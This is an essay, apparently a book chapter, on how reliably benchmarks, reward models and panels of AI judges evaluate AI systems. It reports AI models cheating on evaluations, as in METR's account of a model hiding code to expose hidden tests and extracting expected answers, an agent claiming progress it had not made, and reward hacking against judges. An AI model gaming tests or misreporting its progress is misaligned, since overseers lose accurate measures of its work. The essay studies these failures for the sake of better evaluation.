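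Engineers can prove facts about programs in the same way. The hospital could commission a proof that its software copies every recommended scan date from the report into the summary. Such a proof would cover every possible report, which testing could not do. But it would show only that the dates are copied, and a patient can read a date without understanding why the scan matters.

### Errors in an answer key

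Formal proofs take a lot of work to write, so many benchmarks store a correct answer to each question and compare the system's answer with it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath does this for several hundred difficult mathematics problems. The system submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

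A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking the answer key is itself difficult mathematics. The comparison of answers with the key was always objective, but for many problems the key was wrong or the question was faulty. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that correcting these errors raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly intact. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and had affected the models about equally.

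### SWE-bench and its successors

Program tests have the best-documented history of this kind. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a report and the code from before the project's programmers fixed the problem, and has to write its own fix. It has no access to the tests, which come from the programmers' fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The system's fix counts as correct only if every test passes.

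A program either passes a test or fails it, whatever anyone thinks of the code. But a fix that works can still fail if the test was written for a different fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required a warning message with specific wording. The programmers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the AI system couldn't see, and the problem report didn't mention a warning.

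In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software developers screen 1,699 of the problems, with three independently reviewing each one. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

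Most of the flawed problems had tests that would reject a correct solution. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

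The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so its result doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as if it did. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no legitimate solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, hardly more than the best models already scored.

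GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's later release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. High scores therefore partly reflected what was in the models' training data. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a competitive motive for discrediting a benchmark on which its rivals did well, but the problems are public, so anyone can inspect the examples.

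OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark checked by people, as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 longer, "human-verified" tasks from 41 projects. The best score at its release was 23.3%. Within eight months, the best models reached 80.3% on the 731 public tasks.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of those 286 tasks by running its tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each of the same tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the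 benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents.

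Tests that check too little are more dangerous for training than tests that are too strict, because they reward bad work rather than reject good work. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the programs learned to pass the easiest tests. Lenient tests are also harder to notice because they produce no suspicious failures. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find many lenient tests. In the second audit, neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

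This sequence closely fits the regress argument. At first, programmers' tests were used to judge whether the code was right. Developers then had to judge whether the tests were right, and engineers and AI agents later had to check whether those developers, and the people who verified SWE-bench Pro, had missed anything.

### Three readings of one evaluation

Even when a test is sound, people still have to decide what counts as passing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

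The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

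| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same attempts at the same tasks. The standard rule makes sense for measuring what the model accomplishes by permitted means. But it could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but this left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

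METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

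### Events in the world

Many goals concern what happens after the system has finished its work, which even a capable judge can't observe from the work alone. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested this with an AI agent that repeatedly revised its own work. A program that simulated users measured whether each revision had helped, and the researchers isolated the agent from this program.

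The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A strong AI judge was not much more reliable. It read the complete work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the revisions it accepted made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the judge could tell from the work itself whether it had succeeded, it accepted no false progress.

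Park and Choi conclude that the judge's access to evidence mattered more than the quality of the judge. Their study was a small pilot in a simulated world that somebody had to write, so the exact percentages mean little. But the contrast between the two tasks supports the idea that some evaluators need better evidence rather than better judgement.

The hospital could avoid the need for a simulation by training its system on a real event, such as attendance at the second scan. But the system might learn to write that the spot in the lung is probably cancer. If attendance then rose from 60 to 90 of every 100 patients, the measure would have improved even though every patient had been misinformed. Attendance records also take three months to arrive, while a doctor can judge a summary in minutes.

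### Errors that people found and repaired

These failures are also evidence against the most pessimistic form of the regress argument, in which each new evaluator is no better than the last. Epoch AI's reviewers found errors that the original experts had missed, and the corrected FrontierMath measures mathematical ability better than the earlier version did.

The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is weaker evidence of improvement. The two audits selected problems differently, so we can't use them to tell which benchmark has the higher share of broken tasks. But SWE-bench Pro did leak less. When OpenAI tried to make models recite the benchmark's solutions, it found fewer and milder cases than with Verified, and no model produced a complete original fix word for word.

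Checking has also become easier. OpenAI argues that AI models can now inspect tests, code and failed attempts in detail that was recently too expensive. Its automated filter seems to have raised few false alarms, since the engineers' most common verdict was never "not broken" for any of the 286 tasks it flagged. The same advances that let systems exploit a flawed test can therefore help people find the flaw. It helped that people could demonstrate these flaws. Two engineers who disagree about a test can read the task, write a correct solution and run it against the test.

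Repair takes time, though, and people rely on the scores in the meantime. OpenAI's audit came eighteen months after the release of SWE-bench Verified, and until then companies reported their scores on it when they launched new models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should include an audit trail. Publishers would have to disclose audit results, checks for leaked answers and any hidden requirements in the tests. They would also have to give a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. This wouldn't guarantee sound tests, but it would let buyers and researchers see how much the tests behind a score had been checked.

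### How much can people check this way?

Even a flawless test says nothing about the tasks it leaves out. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a company that develops a model. They define a model's value to society as

Σ μ(f) × (the model's score on task f)

where μ(f) is how much task f matters and the sum runs over every task that people care about. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. If it publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer gains nothing in the game by improving the model on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list can guarantee the best result for society if it leaves tasks out.

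Their remedy is to keep the tests private and choose among them at random. Suppose the hospital announces that it will test summaries for reading level and scan dates. A developer then has no reason to improve how the summaries explain drug allergies. If the hospital instead draws its tests at random from a secret list, a developer who suspects that allergies are on the list has a reason to improve that explanation, even if the hospital never thought to include them. In the model, society loses little as long as the developer's guess about the tests is close to what people need.

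A hidden test becomes less secret each time it is used. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and there are N tasks in total, the upper limit that Truong and colleagues derive for society's loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 1,000 tasks and 20 revealed per round, this fraction is 9% after five rounds and 50% after fifty. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes each score less reliable. A test can also be less secret for one developer than for others. OpenAI, for example, helped fund FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep adding new tasks in response to outside feedback, so people still have to notice what is missing, because no test rewards work on a task that neither side has thought of.

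Outcomes can be checked in much of mathematics and programming, and in some part of almost any job. In the hospital, a program can confirm that a summary gives the right size for the nodule and the right date for the scan. It is harder to check whether the patient is correctly informed. The hospital could quiz a sample of patients, but somebody would have to write the questions and decide which answers showed understanding. OpenAI faced a similar limit with GDPval, its benchmark for professional work. Experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

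## What can several evaluators do that one cannot?

The hospital could average the scores of several evaluators, called a panel, for whatever a program can't check. The panel might include the model trained on doctors' judgements, one trained on nurses' judgements, and two general-purpose chatbots from different companies. If one of the four overrates long summaries and another underrates them, averaging partly cancels their errors, but it doesn't remove an error that all four share, such as overrating a confident tone.

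### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that a panel has J evaluators, that each evaluator's errors have the same variance s², and that the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is r. If r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 the evaluators all make the same errors. The error in the panel's average score then has the variance

s² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

This follows from the rule that the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The panel has J variances of s² and J(J − 1) ordered pairs with an average covariance of rs². Averaging the errors divides their sum by J, which divides the variance by J².

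As the panel grows, 1/J shrinks towards zero but r(J − 1)/J approaches r. If the errors are positively correlated, no number of evaluators can bring the variance below rs². The same result gives the effective number of evaluators, which is how many evaluators with unrelated errors would do as well as the panel:

J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, four evaluators count as 1.6 independent evaluators, and nine count as 1.8. The limit is 1/r, so no panel can count as more than 2 at r = 0.5, or more than 10 at r = 0.1.

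Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The reduction can be large for AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth about two independent ones, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten are worth about 3.5.

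With the hospital's first evaluator, only half of any gain in score was real. With four such evaluators whose errors were unrelated, four fifths would be. At r = 0.5, four evaluators raise the real share only to 62%, and infinitely many would raise it to two thirds. (These figures assume, as before, that the errors are normally distributed and independent of worth.)

### Searching for the panel's errors

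The remaining error matters more when the hospital uses the panel to pick the best of many drafts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, limit how far the winner's score can overstate its worth. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, K is the number of drafts and extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, the expected overstatement is at most

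√(2v log K)

plus any fixed amount by which the panel overrates every draft for the same report. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the K drafts, and this expression limits the expected size of that largest error.

The following limits are for s = 1 and r = 0.5, with no fixed amount to add:

| Panel | 32 drafts | 1,000,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.63 | 5.26 |
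| Four evaluators | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| Infinitely many | 1.86 | 3.72 |

An infinite panel halves v, which lowers the limit as much as reducing the number of drafts from K to √K. An infinite panel choosing from a million drafts therefore has the same limit as one evaluator choosing from a thousand. But the limit grows slowly with the number of drafts, and only doubles between 32 drafts and a million.

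These are upper limits, and the actual overstatement can be well below them. When the hospital's first evaluator chose from sixteen drafts, the winner's score overstated its worth by 1.25 points, while the limit was 2.35. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of drafts, with 50,000 prompts for each, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. They made the simulated errors normally distributed, so the simulation checks the mathematics but not whether real evaluators behave the same way.

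As with a single evaluator, only errors that differ between drafts do harm. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, these errors make the winner worse than the best available draft by at most 2√(2v log K).

Both limits also apply to a system that changes its later drafts in response to earlier scores, but only if the panel's errors still average zero and stay within the same range of variation after every change. Training can violate this condition, so the limits are more useful for a panel that filters finished drafts than for one that supplies the training reward.

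### What disagreement reveals

Disagreements within a panel are also evidence of mistakes, which a single evaluator can't provide. Suppose two evaluators mark 100 summaries as safe or unsafe and disagree about 30 of them. Exactly one evaluator is wrong in each of those 30 cases, so at least one of them has made 15 or more mistakes. The hospital can conclude this without knowing the right answer for any of the summaries.

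*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of logic to design alarms that detect when at least one judge must be below a required accuracy, though they can't identify which one. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, since two judges that agree on all 100 summaries could both be right or share the same mistakes. If the hospital adds an answer key and the alarm goes off, the key may be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel presents the method as a way to ease the regress, not to end it.

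It is tempting to go further and treat the amount of disagreement as a measure of the panel's error. To see why this fails, we can split each evaluator's error into a part that the whole panel shares and a part that is private to that evaluator. Disagreement depends only on the private parts, which averaging largely removes. If we measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's mean, and no evaluator is generally stricter than another, its expected value is

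s² × (1 − r)(J − 1)/J

If four evaluators with s = 1 make unrelated errors (r = 0), their expected disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the panel's error is 0.25. If r is 0.9, the expected disagreement falls to a tenth of that, 0.075, but the variance of the panel's error rises to 0.925, which makes the panel much less accurate.

Disagreement might still help developers choose which examples to train on. Afrin and Shihab tested this by training a small language model on the prompts the judges disagreed about most and comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen prompts. They repeated the comparison three times. An outside judge scored the models trained on disputed prompts 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the method could also have made no difference or done slight harm.

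### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Shared errors are harder to deal with, because the panel's scores contain no information that separates them from true worth. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few steps:

1. Each score is the draft's true worth plus the evaluator's error.
2. For each draft, choose any number h and add it to the true worth.
3. Subtract the same h from every evaluator's error on that draft.
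4. Every score stays the same, because h cancels out.
5. So every average, correlation and measure of disagreement that anyone could calculate from the scores also stays the same.

Suppose three evaluators score two summaries of the report about the lung nodule, one reassuring and one candid. The scores fit both of these cases:

| | Reassuring summary | Candid summary |
|---|---|---|
| The three scores | 7, 8, 9 | 6, 5, 7 |
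| Case A: true worth | 8 | 6 |
| Case A: errors | −1, 0, +1 | 0, −1, +1 |
| Case B: true worth | 6 | 8 |
| Case B: errors | +1, +2, +3 | −2, −3, −1 |

All three evaluators prefer the reassuring summary. In case A they are right, but in case B they all overrate reassurance and the candid summary is better. Correcting each evaluator for general leniency wouldn't show which case holds, because its average error over the two summaries is the same in both. A fourth evaluator wouldn't help either, because its scores would also fit both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in human behaviour.

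Evaluators sometimes all make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families on 198 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models gave an answer that was marked wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four cases, the models shared a faulty assumption or shortcut. The panel had no such failures on 530 mathematics problems. The four real failures were about 2% of the science questions, but these questions were not chosen to fool the panel, and a system optimised against a panel tends to find answers that fool it.

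This result limits how much mutual checking can help end the regress. A panel can reduce its members' private errors without a higher judge. But if the hospital appoints a second panel to look for errors the members share, and that panel supplies only more scores, the same five steps apply to both panels together. Eventually the hospital needs outside evidence or an assumption in its place.

### Assumptions that replace outside evidence

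Some methods try to separate quality from shared error by assuming something about how the two differ. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden factors that explain why judges' scores rise and fall together, and usually treats the strongest as quality. The others might be a shared bias toward length or a particular style. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8%.

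The assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor is reasonable when the answers range from very good to very bad. It is less safe when a system has optimised its answers for high scores, because these may differ more in how well they exploit the judges than in quality. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail, and one of their alternatives uses a small set of examples rated by people.

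Developers have to make assumptions even when they know which bias they are looking for. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied judges that prefer elaborate answers. One, GPT-4o-mini, chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. A common remedy is to add a term for elaborateness to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate the size of the bias and subtract it. But a judge that overrates elaborate answers produces the same comparisons as an unbiased judge would if the elaborate answers really were better. In 48 sets of comparisons by real AI judges, every possible size of the bias fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this.

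The software still gives an estimate, because it assumes that elaborateness has nothing to do with quality. When Xu and colleagues built test answers that met this assumption, the correction helped five biased judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. When better answers are more elaborate, the correction can remove real quality from the estimate. The hospital could easily make this mistake, since a summary that explains why the second scan matters has to be longer than one that leaves out the explanation.

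A better approach is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. If the two versions are equally good, any difference between their scores is bias, and researchers can estimate its size from the comparisons. Somebody still has to decide whether the versions are equally good. For a frightened patient, for example, a warmer wording might be better because she would keep reading. The test also covers only the biases that people think of, and a panel may share others.

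### Anchors and their errors

An anchor is a source of evidence from outside the panel about the target value. For example, the hospital could ask patients who have read a summary what they will do next, and compare their answers with the radiologist's recommendation. If this comparison measured understanding perfectly, subtracting it from the panel's scores would reveal the panel's errors, including those its evaluators share.

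Real anchors contain errors, since a patient may guess correctly or misread a question. When the hospital subtracts the anchor from the evaluators' scores for a summary, the anchor's error becomes part of every evaluator's apparent error and looks exactly like an error the panel shares. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the panel's error had a true variance of 0.625, but the measured variance was 1.626 when the anchor's own errors had a variance of 1. Disagreement among the evaluators does not reveal this problem, because the anchor's error shifts all their apparent errors equally.

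Their remedy is to use two anchors. Let e be the panel's error on a summary, and let a and b be the errors of the anchors. Subtracting each anchor from the panel's score gives e − a and e − b, and the product of these is

e² − ea − eb + ab

If all the errors average zero and are unrelated to one another, the last three terms average zero over many summaries. This leaves the average of e², which is the variance of the panel's error. In the simulation, this method gave 0.623, almost exactly the true value.

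The result depends on those assumptions. If patients in two quizzes make the same mistakes because the same person wrote both, ab no longer averages zero and the panel looks worse than it is. Errors that the anchors share with the panel are more dangerous. If the quiz writers, like the evaluators, never thought to ask about the second scan, the anchors would overrate the reassuring summary just as the panel does, and subtracting them would hide the panel's mistake.

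More scores can't rule this out, because subtracting h from the anchors' errors as well would leave every observation unchanged. The case for an anchor therefore has to rest on how it works. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, rather than two similar language models. They compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The correlation between the models' rankings of answers was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to put answers in opposite orders. At least one of them must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where no exact checker is available.

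Good anchors are also expensive. Developers often hope to test a few cases properly, use them to estimate an AI judge's average bias, and then rely on the judge for everything else. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on this approach for yes-or-no scores. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. If the hospital needed 2,000 patient tests without a judge to measure how often its system misleads people, it would still need at least 1,000 with one, however many summaries the judge scored. In the researchers' experiments, the savings were usually even smaller.

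They also show why high agreement with trusted labels isn't enough. A judge that matches the labels 90% of the time could still overstate one system's success rate by 10 percentage points and understate another's by 10. It could then rank the two systems wrongly even if their true success rates were almost 20 points apart.

Simpler decisions need fewer labels. Xu and colleagues used trusted labels only to decide whether to apply their correction for elaborate answers. With ten or more labels, their check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though they note that the true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

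### A test with five evaluators

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels of real evaluators on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model, with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems. Five open reward models from three families scored the answers, and Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 possible panels of these models. They used 120 problems to tune the methods, 80 to estimate the panels' errors and the remaining 120 for the final test. An answer was worth 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

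Compared with the average single evaluator, the panel of five picked a correct answer on only about 3% more of the problems (0.028, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.058). It more clearly reduced overstatement of the winner's worth, by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139) after correction for each problem's general level of scores.

Still, the panel's plain average picked a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, while a perfect evaluator would have found one on about 37%. Afrin and Shihab tried other ways of combining the scores, including *CARE*, but none was reliably better at picking correct answers than the plain average. With only 120 problems and so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

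In a separate test, with answers from two small language models, four of the reward models counted as only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Adding the other three to a single evaluator reduced the overstatement by a third for one language model and by nearly half for the other, but the shortfall from the best available answer shrank by only 10% and 16%. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, and they argue that any noise in such a measure would look like shared error. The four evaluators may be more independent than 1.5 suggests.

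Afrin and Shihab also tried to give a guarantee for real evaluators, without assuming normally distributed errors. They estimated the variance of a panel's error on the mathematics problems with the two-anchor method, using the known answers as one anchor and a separate reward model as the other. They then added a safety margin for the small sample and calculated how large the winner's error could be. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the safety margin was about 0.61. The guarantee was correct, but in all 855 cases they examined it was no tighter than the limit already set by the range of the scores.

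The known answers in this test contain no noise, so it didn't show whether the method works with two imperfect anchors, as the hospital would need it to. The experiments also used no human raters and no large language models as generators, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that the results carry over to either. They estimate that reducing the safety margin to the size of the variance would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. A computer can check that many sums in moments, but if the hospital needed a similar number of pairs, it would have to find out what patients had understood from 200,000 summaries.

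## How independent are real evaluators, and do panels stop reward hacking?

The hospital can only pick evaluators that seem different and measure how often they fail together. It can't set how strongly their errors are correlated. Early experiments with panels used nearly identical reward models.

### Copies of one reward model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, this time using panels of small reward models. A reward model with seven billion parameters again stood in for human raters. Each panel had five members, and in the main runs each member had 44 million parameters. All five trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. Because human raters often disagree, they also ran a version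 in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

They compared three ways of combining the five scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score, called worst-case scoring
- the mean minus a constant times the variance, which penalises disagreement

Suppose four members give a summary 4 points and the fifth gives it 9. The mean is 5, the lowest score is 4, and the penalised score is 3 if the constant is 0.5. A summary that all five members score at 5 gets 5 under every rule. The two summaries therefore tie on the mean, but the one the members agree on scores higher under the other two rules.

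With correct labels, using any of the three rules to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, although taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, while the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL penalty was enough to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the results noticeably worse.

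This is good evidence that panels can remove errors that come from chance. But the wrong labels were random, and the experiment had no human labellers whose shared prejudices all five members could learn.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human judgements and varied how much the members of each panel had in common. They trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each copy into five reward models. They could then compare panels whose members came from different pretraining runs with panels whose members shared one run and differed only in fine-tuning.

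The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same sixteen drafts more than half the time. When one model picked a winner, models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate it too, while models from other runs scored it much lower. So some of the shared error came from pretraining, before the models had learned from any human preferences.

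Panels of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than panels from a single run, and both worked better than one reward model. Neither kind of panel eliminated reward hacking. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for overall quality wrote ones that were too long. Chat assistants overused formulaic answers. In one case, every member of a panel favorably rated a long reply that didn't answer the question.

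Fu and Xue (2026) retested panels of this kind in *UMM-RM*, using four members that differed only in their seeds. On one set of human helpfulness judgements, averaging raised accuracy from 44.6% to 55.0%, a large gain but still not much better than chance. Their own method, which merges several specialised parts into one reward model, generally did better than the panels in training. But its true scores also peaked and then fell, as measured by a larger reward model. That larger model had learned from the same human preferences as the panels, so it could easily have missed errors in those preferences.

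### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Choosing models from different companies seems a better way to get independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) checked this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, random errors would match 13% of the time, and the models' errors matched 42% of the time. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a panel that picks a tempting wrong option is still wrong.

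Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

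Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the marker counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the marker had got wrong.

A comparison across levels of ability has to allow for the fact that good models agree simply by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured

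(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, the result would be 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it.

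Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model got 71% of answers right and a large Llama model 67%. In a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The researchers don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

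### Panels of AI judges

Multiple-choice answers are only indirect evidence about judging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine models from seven families as judges. In most of the tests, a judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

On the main test, the nine judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

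The panel hardly ever beat its best member. The last column estimates how a panel with the same individual error rates would have done if its members had erred independently:

| Test (1,000 items each) | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
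| RewardBench, choosing an answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without trusted labels. Some items were ambiguous, so the majority view may not be the only reasonable one. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

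Newer judges are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs of answers, with an error correlation of 0.56. Five small open models averaged 66%, with a correlation of 0.20. These averages imply that when one of the three strong judges is wrong, any given one of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. For the open models, the figure is 47%, compared with 34% under independence.

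Two strong judges are still both wrong on only about 5% of the pairs, compared with 16% for two open models. Replacing weak judges with strong ones is therefore worthwhile on such tasks, but a second strong judge adds less than its accuracy suggests. The advantage of strong judges is smaller on a test of which answer is safer, where the three strong judges averaged only 71% accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

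### When every member is wrong

Correlations between pairs of evaluators leave out something important. Suppose the hospital has two possible panels, each with three evaluators, and tests both on 100 summaries. In both panels, every evaluator misjudges 20 summaries and every pair misjudges 10 of the same ones, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.375. The panels can still fail in very different ways:

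| Number of summaries misjudged by | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three evaluators | 10 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly one | 30 | 0 |
| None | 60 | 70 |

With panel A, the hospital can't get more than 90 summaries right, however it chooses among the evaluators' verdicts. With panel B, at least one evaluator is always right, but a simple majority vote would get 30 summaries wrong. To do better, the hospital would have to know which evaluator to trust. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail at once. The hospital has to measure that directly, on cases with trusted labels.

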